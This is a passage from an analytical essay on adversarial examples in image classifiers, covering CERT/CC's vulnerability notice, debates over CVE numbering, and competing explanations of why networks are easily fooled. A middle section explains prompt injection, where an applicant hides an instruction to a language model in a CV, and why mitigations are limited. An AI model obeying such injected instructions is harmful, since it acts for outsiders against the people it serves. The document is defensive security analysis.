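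CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no "specific practical solution" and made two general recommendations instead of announcing a patch. The first was for developers to use adversarial training and test their models against known attacks, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. The second was to surround a classifier with other safeguards, as they would any software. CERT/CC warned against defences that only preprocess the input or hide the gradient, because these fail once the attacker knows about them.

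The notice's severity score is 0 out of 10 because CERT/CC left the scoring form blank, not because the flaw is harmless. The form has questions such as whether an attacker can act over a network and how much damage an attack does, and the answers depend on what a classifier is used for. The notice's examples include a speech recogniser that transcribes a recording wrongly and a Tesla that researchers made change lanes on a closed course in 2019 by putting stickers on the road.

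CERT/CC was more definite about the cause than the research allows. It wrote that the vulnerability "results from using gradient descent" and that an attacker can always fool such a classifier. But networks are already easy to fool before training, and on some artificial data gradient descent finds a robust network. "Always" is also too strong. The formal definition sets no lower limit on ε, so the claim would have to hold for arbitrarily small ε, yet robustness certificates prove that for many test images no attack within a small limit can succeed. The notice was still a sound warning to people who run classifiers, because switching suppliers would not have solved the problem.

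### From a wrong setting to a flawed algorithm

Spring and colleagues, who include three of the notice's four authors, asked what would happen if flaws like this one received CVE numbers. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international program that assigns a number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability. It had about 140,000 entries by August 2020, and much security work depends on them. For example, US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and "known" usually means having a CVE number. This flaw has no CVE number, only CERT/CC's own, VU#425163.

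Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a vulnerability can occur:

| Level | What is at fault | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The settings of one installation | A Linux server with a system folder that anyone can change | Correct the setting |
| Implementation | The code of one product | A buffer overflow in TensorFlow | Install a corrected version |
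| Protocol | A standard that many products follow | Flaws in Bluetooth | Change the standard and the products that follow it |
| Algorithm | A method that protocols and products use | MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file | Replace the algorithm |

CVE-2018-10055 is a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. It is an ordinary fault in the library's code and has nothing to do with learning. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Developers can find the instruction responsible, add a length check and release a new version. Users can tell from their version number whether they need the update.

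An adversarial example can fool a network even when TensorFlow runs the network without error. The arithmetic is correct, as it was in the nine-weight network, and no check on the input's length or format would catch a photograph with slightly altered pixels. Spring and colleagues wrote, "we do not know what lines of code to change", and treated the flaw in VU#425163 as an algorithm vulnerability, like the one in MD5.

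The comparison with MD5 is only partly helpful. By 2008 researchers could make two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, but software makers could switch to other fingerprint algorithms. Nobody knows of a substitute for ordinary neural networks that classifies photographs as accurately and also withstands small perturbations.

### Scores of 0 and 10 for the same flaw

Spring and colleagues also tried filling in the severity form that CERT/CC had left blank. The form's guidance is to assume a reasonable worst case. An attacker might act over a network without logging in, with little difficulty and no help from the user. Fooling a classifier in a car might cause a crash, so the damage could extend well beyond the classifier. These answers gave the maximum score of 10.0, which Spring and colleagues didn't think was reasonable either. They suspected that the scoring system was unsuitable,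 since an algorithm has so many uses that a "reasonable" worst case means little.

They then checked the CVE program's rules as they stood in 2020. A flaw should count as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy, and for a classifier that policy might be a limit on its error rate. Another rule covers flaws in a function or specification that many products share. If there is a safe way to use it, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own CVE number, and if there isn't, a single number covers every product. Floating-point arithmetic belongs to the first case, because its rounding errors can do harm, as they did in the Patriot battery, but programmers know how to allow for them. Nobody knew a safe way to train a network by gradient descent, so VU#425163 seemed to deserve a single number.

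Several people at CERT/CC, including some of the paper's authors, still preferred to list the flaw as a general type of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody has a clear duty to fix the flaw. Some classifiers have little or no exposure to input from attackers. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE number, which would be impossible here. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

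They also considered assigning CVE numbers to individual trained networks. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern stopped two widely used networks from detecting the person wearing it. A notice about those networks could give concrete advice, such as using infrared cameras, because a pattern of heat is harder to make than a printed one. But every known network was vulnerable, so every released network would have an open CVE number, and researchers might become less willing to share theirs. CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's face recognition software, Face ID, was already a possible precedent. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but gave no details.

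The T-shirt also shows that real attacks may not resemble the ones in most experiments. Researchers usually limit perturbations to a small ε because this makes the problem mathematically manageable, but a printed pattern can be conspicuous as long as the shirt still looks like a T-shirt. Spring and colleagues doubt that attackers would keep to a small ε, since someone who can change a file can usually change all of it.

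### Four differences from ordinary vulnerabilities

In July 2022, research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held a workshop for security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's conclusions, including four ways vulnerabilities in AI systems differ from those in ordinary software.

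The vulnerabilities usually come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. This makes them hard to predict before training, and afterwards there are too many possible inputs to test. Repairs are also harder, and sometimes none is feasible. Developers may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive and make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training has both drawbacks.

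Some vulnerabilities are short-lived. A company may retrain its model continually on new data, or adapt a central model separately for many devices, so an attack or defence that works on one version may not work on another. But this applies more to particular attacks than to the general weakness, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks and an attacker can compute new perturbations for a new version.

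It is also often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues mention people who wear sunglasses, which make it harder for a face recognition system to identify them. These people may be trying to evade the system, or they may just be shielding their eyes from the sun. When a database runs a visitor's text as a command, the programmer clearly didn't intend it, but a classifier's developers have no equally clear standard for judging every altered image.

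Despite these differences, Musser and colleagues thought organisations could analyse the risks with existing methods, perhaps with some adjustments. A company that can't remove a flaw can still decide whether the system is worth using, what it should control and what should happen when it makes a mistake. The workshop's participants expected companies to keep using more systems with known flaws and to concentrate on limiting the harm. They saw no need to change anti-hacking laws. Their approach seems sensible, especially as most of the known attacks had taken place in research settings, and it doesn't require anyone to know what causes the flaws.

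### How the catalogues treat the flaw now

Official guidance has since become more detailed, but it has no repair to recommend. Spring and colleagues had criticised an early draft of the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, for leaving out failures in deployed systems. The 2025 version, by Vassilev and colleagues, also covers attacks on AI supply chains and on language models. It classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which target a trained model, and separates them from poisoning attacks, which tamper with its training. These categories give researchers and security staff a shared vocabulary for what attackers do, but they don't identify what is wrong with the software.

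MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses has an entry for adversarial examples, *CWE-1039*. It covers products that recognise things such as images or sounds but don't properly detect or handle inputs altered to mislead them. MITRE considers this weakness very abstract and advises careful review before anyone files a real vulnerability under it. Few people have done so. By July 2026, GCVE's *CWE-1039* listed six vulnerabilities, compared with more than 28,000 for SQL injection. For a broader count, Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, and only about 0.52% fell into the category of adversarial AI.

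Even the few cases under CWE-1039 don't all belong together. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* places the entry among weaknesses that apply only to AI, yet one case is a flaw in how Cisco's network security software inspects file transfers, and another involves misuse of a chatbot. The case closest to an adversarial image is a flaw in Windows Hello, the part of Windows that can recognise a user's face. The flaw allowed an attacker at the machine to impersonate someone. Microsoft listed the affected versions, rated its severity 5.1 and released an update in April 2025.

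If a flaw of this kind is in one company's software, a notice can therefore list the affected product and versions, and the company can release a patch. But Microsoft doesn't explain the cause or how the update works in its record. Stopping one method of impersonation is also much easier than making face recognition robust in general.

Some of the defences that GCVE lists for CWE-1039 are doubtful. One is to transform inputs before they reach the model, a method CERT/CC had warned against. Another is to give less detailed outputs so that attackers learn less from them. This may slow attackers down, but they can still train a substitute from the model's answers alone, as Biggio and colleagues did.

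The CVE program has taken years to work out its position on AI. In August 2024 the CVE Board (2024) was still discussing whether poor output from an AI product could count as a vulnerability, and how to identify versions of services that change daily. The following January, the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey of its AI working group on when to assign CVE numbers had "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted guidance, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems were in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

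It is unclear whether the current rules cover adversarial examples. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, the organisations that assign numbers can't base a decision solely on whether a product uses AI. They should assign a number even if no repair exists, and a shared function that nobody can use safely still gets a single number. These rules would favour a number for VU#425163. But a record must name at least one affected product, and a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. That exception could well cover a malware detector that learns from examples.

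AI companies have generally not applied CVE numbers to models. OpenAI (2025) assigns them for its own products but excludes model behaviour such as hallucinations and "jailbreaks", in which users get a model to ignore its restrictions. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues more generally that a model fooled by an altered image is still working as designed, and that the application is at fault for failing to detect or limit such inputs. It compares this to SQL injection, where the database works correctly and the program that uses it is faulty.

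The comparison fails for repairs because a programmer can replace a faulty SQL query, but nobody knows how to write an application that reliably detects adversarial images. NVIDIA's approach identifies who is responsible, but not what they should change. NVIDIA argues more convincingly that a CVE number for one model would be of little use if every model is open to the same attacks. Models do differ in robustness, but users would learn more about this from a published test result than from a CVE number.

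### Prompt injection has a different cause

Another common flaw in AI systems is prompt injection, which affects language models. Developers often give a model their own instructions combined with text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes the outside text so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C describes a system that helps recruiters assess job applications, where an applicant could hide an instruction to the model in a CV.

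Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a program also joins a command to someone else's text. MITRE's catalogue lists prompt injection as a form of command injection, according to CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a page in another vulnerability database. In December 2025, David C argued that the comparison was dangerous because it could lead developers to expect a similar fix.

A parameterised query works because the database software handles commands and values differently. A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Blocking suspicious phrases is even less reliable, because an attacker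 can reword an instruction in endless ways. It has much the same weakness as stripping quotation marks from a login form.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. He recommends that developers limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. For example, while a model is reading an email from a stranger, that code could block the model's access to any tool the stranger shouldn't be able to use. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, though this is a judgement about current language models rather than a proof.

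Adversarial images have a different cause from prompt injection. An image classifier receives only data, so it has no instructions to keep separate from that data. GoogLeNet answered "gibbon" for the panda photograph because the altered pixels moved the image across a nearby decision boundary. The text in a prompt injection attack can be plain language that a person would also recognise as an instruction, and it doesn't have to be almost identical to harmless text. A language model that was unaffected by small perturbations could therefore still follow an instruction from the wrong person.

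Security specialists can explain prompt injection much as they explain SQL injection, as the result of a missing boundary between instructions and data, but they don't know how to build that boundary into a language model. For adversarial images, researchers don't yet agree on the cause.

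## How the explanations compare and why none has prevailed

Surveys have called the cause of adversarial examples unresolved since at least 2017, when Yuan and colleagues described it as "still an open question". They grouped the proposed causes into gaps in the training data, limitations of the model, and data for which no robust model exists. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Akhtar, Mian and colleagues reported a wider impression that the phenomenon was "still not fully understood", although more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences had appeared since Akhtar and Mian's previous survey in 2018.

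Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that there was "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism", and Salvatore and colleagues wrote much the same in March 2026. Both were introducing explanations of their own, so they had a reason to describe the question as open, but the surveys had no such reason. The list of candidate explanations is still growing. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) names at least five earlier ones without choosing between them, then investigates another.

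### Claims to have found the cause

Some researchers write as though they have the answer. Synced's *Adversarial Examples Aren’t Bugs, They’re Features* (2019) quoted Ilyas and colleagues' claim that vulnerability is "a direct result of our models’ sensitivity to well-generalizing features". Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) complained that the field had "no simple testable explanation" and offered the dimpled manifold model. Durgule treats it as understood that adversarial examples come from "the inherent geometry of models", and Salvatore and colleagues believe that large high-confidence regions are the fundamental reason adversarial examples exist.

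One of these claims could be right, but each is about a different cause, so together they are further evidence that researchers disagree. Ilyas and colleagues probably have the best case, because their relabelling experiment had a surprising result that other researchers reproduced. But even they later said they had meant to explain many adversarial examples, not all.

Stevinson and colleagues write that the field recognises that "no single explanation accounts for all adversarial vulnerability". This may be the closest researchers have come to agreement. They have also made progress by ruling out some explanations. For example, Paiton and colleagues concluded from their measurements that adversarial examples are neither isolated pockets nor the result of sharp spikes in the decision boundary.

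### The explanations against the facts

In the table below, an explanation predicts a fact if the fact follows from its central idea, at least for the kind of data it assumes. It accommodates a fact if it needs an extra assumption to explain the fact or has the fact built in from the start. The last column refers to the finding that a network trained on perturbed images with the wrong labels can still classify ordinary images.

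| Explanation | Tiny changes are enough | Changes look like noise | Examples transfer | Adversarial training lowers accuracy | Relabelled images still teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary shape | Predicts | Predicts | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates |
| High-dimensional geometry | Predicts | Leaves out | Accommodates | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Limited data | Predicts | Accommodates | Accommodates | Leaves out | Leaves out |
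| Non-robust features | Accommodates | Accommodates | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
| Training and architecture | Predicts | Leaves out | Predicts | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Superposition | Predicts | Accommodates | Predicts | Accommodates | Accommodates |
| Large high-confidence regions | Accommodates | Accommodates | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out |

Some entries are debatable. "Boundary shape" covers several theories, and no single one supports every entry in the row. For example, the linear explanation accounts for transfer, but the dimpled manifold model does not. The non-robust features explanation accommodates the small size of perturbations only because it defines those features as ones that a small change can reverse. High-dimensional geometry predicts that errors will be nearby, but the distances calculated for photographs are far larger than attacks need.

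An explanation may fill its row in the table only because it is flexible enough to fit any fact afterwards, which is weaker support than passing a test it could have failed. Gorton and Lewis drew up a similar table of six facts and found that superposition could explain them all. One of those facts, which the table above omits, is that neurons in adversarially trained networks more often correspond to concepts that people recognise. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network with less superposition can give each concept its own neuron. But Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased superposition, so superposition explains this fact less well than it seems to.

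### Which explanations conflict

Some pairs of explanations can't both describe the main cause in the same network. Concentration of measure would tie robustness to the error rate, whereas Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to a property of the network that training can change. Their explanation better fits the results of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

Another real conflict is over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues think the images do, while Stevinson and colleagues think the cause is the feature's overlap with other features inside the network. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the same feature in several image networks.

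Most of the other explanations that seem to conflict are compatible. Yuan and colleagues contrast Goodfellow's view that networks are too linear with another group's view that classifiers are not flexible enough for the task, but both could be true because linear classifiers are especially inflexible. Akhtar and colleagues see an argument by Bubeck and others as weakening the idea that robustness needs huge amounts of data. The argument is that limited data can be enough to identify a robust classifier even when computing one is impossible. But the two results concern different artificial problems, and a real task could be short of both data and computation.

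Akhtar and colleagues also cite studies with conflicting results on whether more accurate networks are more or less robust. The results may conflict partly because the studies measure different kinds of error. Stutz and colleagues distinguished two kinds, and more training data clearly helped with only one of them.

Many of the remaining explanations describe different stages of one process. Non-robust features concern which patterns in the data are useful for prediction, and implicit bias concerns which solution training reaches. Superposition concerns how the network stores that solution, while boundary shape and high-confidence regions describe the result. Saying that the boundary passes close to every photograph almost restates the problem, so an explanation based on its shape must also explain how the boundary formed.

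Salvatore and colleagues object that reliance on non-robust features wouldn't explain why a robust network's entire high-confidence region loses dimensions. But relying less on those features could also cause that loss. A network that ignores faint patterns should need larger changes to a noise image before it confidently calls the image a cat, and the researchers' samples have fewer dimensions when they are further from the original noise.

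### A combined account

According to Stevinson and colleagues, patterns that often occur together in the data influence how a network arranges its features, the arrangement determines which features interfere, and the interference determines which attacks work and whether they transfer. Adding non-robust features and the linear arithmetic gives a fuller account.

Suppose 100 faint patterns help to distinguish dogs from cats. Each averages 0.02 in dogs and −0.02 in cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they vary independently. One pattern alone identifies the animal correctly 58% of the time. Their sum averages 2 in dogs and −2 in cats, with a standard deviation of 1, so it identifies the animal correctly 97.7% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours using all the patterns.

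The network must also store 300 patterns for other kinds of image, and it has too few dimensions to keep them separate. As a result, each pattern also affects the dog score, with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Ordinary photographs of dogs and cats don't contain these patterns, so this interference doesn't hurt the network's test results.

An attacker may now change the patterns by a total L2 distance of 0.4. Changing only the 100 useful ones lowers the dog score by 4. Changing all 400 in the most effective proportions lowers it by about 5.3. The network then gets almost every dog wrong, although no pattern has changed by more than about 0.03.

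A second network, trained on other photographs of the same animals, would learn the same 100 useful patterns but might store the other 300 differently. The same attack lowers this network's score by about 3, so it classifies roughly 15% of dogs correctly. Like real attacks, this one transfers imperfectly, and it would transfer better if the two networks had similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues found some evidence of similar overlaps in their vision transformers. Between CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random starting weights, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99, and similar classes such as cats and dogs tended to lie close together.

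Nobody has identified the faint patterns in photographs or measured all the overlaps in an image network, so nobody can use this account to calculate how close the boundary should be to a given picture. It is also unclear how much each stage contributes, although overlap at the very end of a vision transformer seems to matter little. The example is entirely linear, so a single-step attack on it would be the best possible, whereas attacks on real networks work much better with many steps. The account also doesn't explain why people, who seem slightly sensitive to some of the same perturbations, are so rarely misled by them.

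### Why the evidence has not decided

Most of the proofs concern data or networks much simpler than real ones. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025), for instance, concerns networks with random weights, as do several earlier theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, checked whether the theorems about high-dimensional cubes apply to real pictures. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, as well as AI-generated images, and shrank each one to several sizes so that the content stayed the same. They estimated how much of the cube a class occupies by fitting a box around its images.

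The share of the cube that the boxes filled shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. With classes packed this tightly, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Yet in tests on 192 trained networks, larger images were easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that dimension matters, but leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

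In large networks, researchers also can't change one suspected cause, such as superposition, without changing others. Instead, they usually compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. But adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the data and flattens it, shrinks the high-confidence regions, reduces reliance on faint patterns, and alters superposition. Researchers who measure any one of these will probably find that it changes along with robustness, so the comparison supports nearly every explanation and does little to distinguish between them.

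Studies also differ in what they count as an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions:

1. The perturbation changes the classifier's answer.
2. The new answer is wrong for the perturbed image.
3. The new answer differs from the correct class of the original image.

Suppose a perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into a genuine 8, and the classifier correctly answers "8". This is an adversarial example under the first and third definitions, so even a perfect classifier can have them. The second definition excludes it, so a perfect classifier has none under that definition. The two theorems about "inevitable" adversarial examples use different definitions. Shafahi and colleagues used the first, so their theorem covers perfect classifiers, while Mahloujifar and colleagues used the second, so theirs needs a classifier that already makes errors. The definitions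 nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change the true class, though perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 limit sometimes do change it.

The choice of distance measure can reverse a conclusion. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the average squared change per number. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a typical change of 4.0 brightness steps was enough to fool the network on 90% of seed photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 1.7 steps at 400 by 400. The larger photographs are therefore more vulnerable by this measure. But they are less vulnerable by total L2 distance, which rises from about 1.7 to 4.6 because they contain 39 times as many numbers.

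Finally, researchers often show that something can cause adversarial examples and then present it as the cause. Showing that an attacker could get into a website through SQL injection doesn't show that a particular break-in happened that way, because the attacker could also have guessed a password. Likewise, experiments have shown that wrong labels, too few examples, averaged clusters and overlapping features can each make some network fragile. Stevinson and colleagues are more careful, and point out that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, so the main cause may vary between networks.

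This also makes failed repairs hard to interpret. Suppose a network has one weakness that an attacker can exploit with a perturbation of size 0.30 and an unrelated weakness that requires 0.35. Removing the first would leave the network almost as easy to fool, even though that weakness was real and had caused every successful attack at 0.30.

### The four tests applied

The explanation of SQL injection passed all four tests. The leading explanations of adversarial examples do less well:

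| Explanation | Locates the cause | Changing it changes the behaviour | Yields a repair | Covers unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | One line of code | Yes | Parameterised query | Yes, whatever the visitor types |
| Limited data | Too few examples | Partly | More images, with adversarial training | Partly |
| Non-robust features | Patterns nobody has identified | Partly, but little under stronger attacks | None without adversarial training | Barely |
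| Training and architecture | Averaging, in two-layer networks | Yes in simple networks, somewhat in deep ones | Finer labels or a different activation function | Proved only for artificial data |
| Superposition | Overlapping directions, in toy networks | Yes in toy networks, barely in a vision transformer | None for image networks | Untested |
| Large high-confidence regions | The region, but not what enlarges it | Untested | None yet | Untested |

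The superposition explanation has stronger support in toy networks than its row in the table shows. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes stopped altering that class's inputs. This is close to replacing one line of a program and leaving the rest alone, but they could do it only because they knew what every direction represented.

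The limited-data explanation ranks second, after SQL injection, although it explains few of the facts in the earlier table. It probably ranks so high because more images would help under almost any explanation. They would correct a tilted boundary, reveal which patterns are accidental and fill in gaps between clusters. The benefit of adding images therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

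### A repair without an agreed cause

One could argue that the dispute matters little in practice, because adversarial training already works well enough to be useful, even on images that were not in the training data. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

A partial repair doesn't require an agreed explanation. Adversarial training needs no theory of why networks are fragile, because it makes resistance to attack part of the training objective. Its development has involved much trial and error. Networks trained on single-step attacks had failed against stronger ones. According to Akhtar and colleagues, Eric Wong and colleagues then showed that starting the single step from a random point could produce 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, compared with ten hours for the usual method. Another group partly disputed this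 result.

Researchers don't fully understand adversarial training either. Akhtar and colleagues write that it is "still unclear" how it fits attacked images so well. The first proof that it can do so assumed networks of exponential width, and a later proof reduced this to polynomial width. According to Microsoft, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's theory of feature purification proves that, for certain datasets, ordinary training leaves a ReLU network vulnerable and adversarial training protects it. They attribute the vulnerability to small mixtures of many features that build up in each neuron's weights. Adversarial training removes these mixtures. The idea resembles both averaging and superposition, but the proof covers simplified networks and data.

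Without an agreed cause, researchers also have trouble predicting what else the repair will change. Paiton and colleagues found that, for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training made the wrong classes near a photograph more varied and, they concluded, less closely related to it in meaning. One might have expected a more robust network to confuse a photograph mainly with similar things. A programmer who installs a parameterised query knows which inputs it protects against and why, but someone who trains a network on perturbations of up to 8/255 has to test it on every other kind of change, such as altered contrast.
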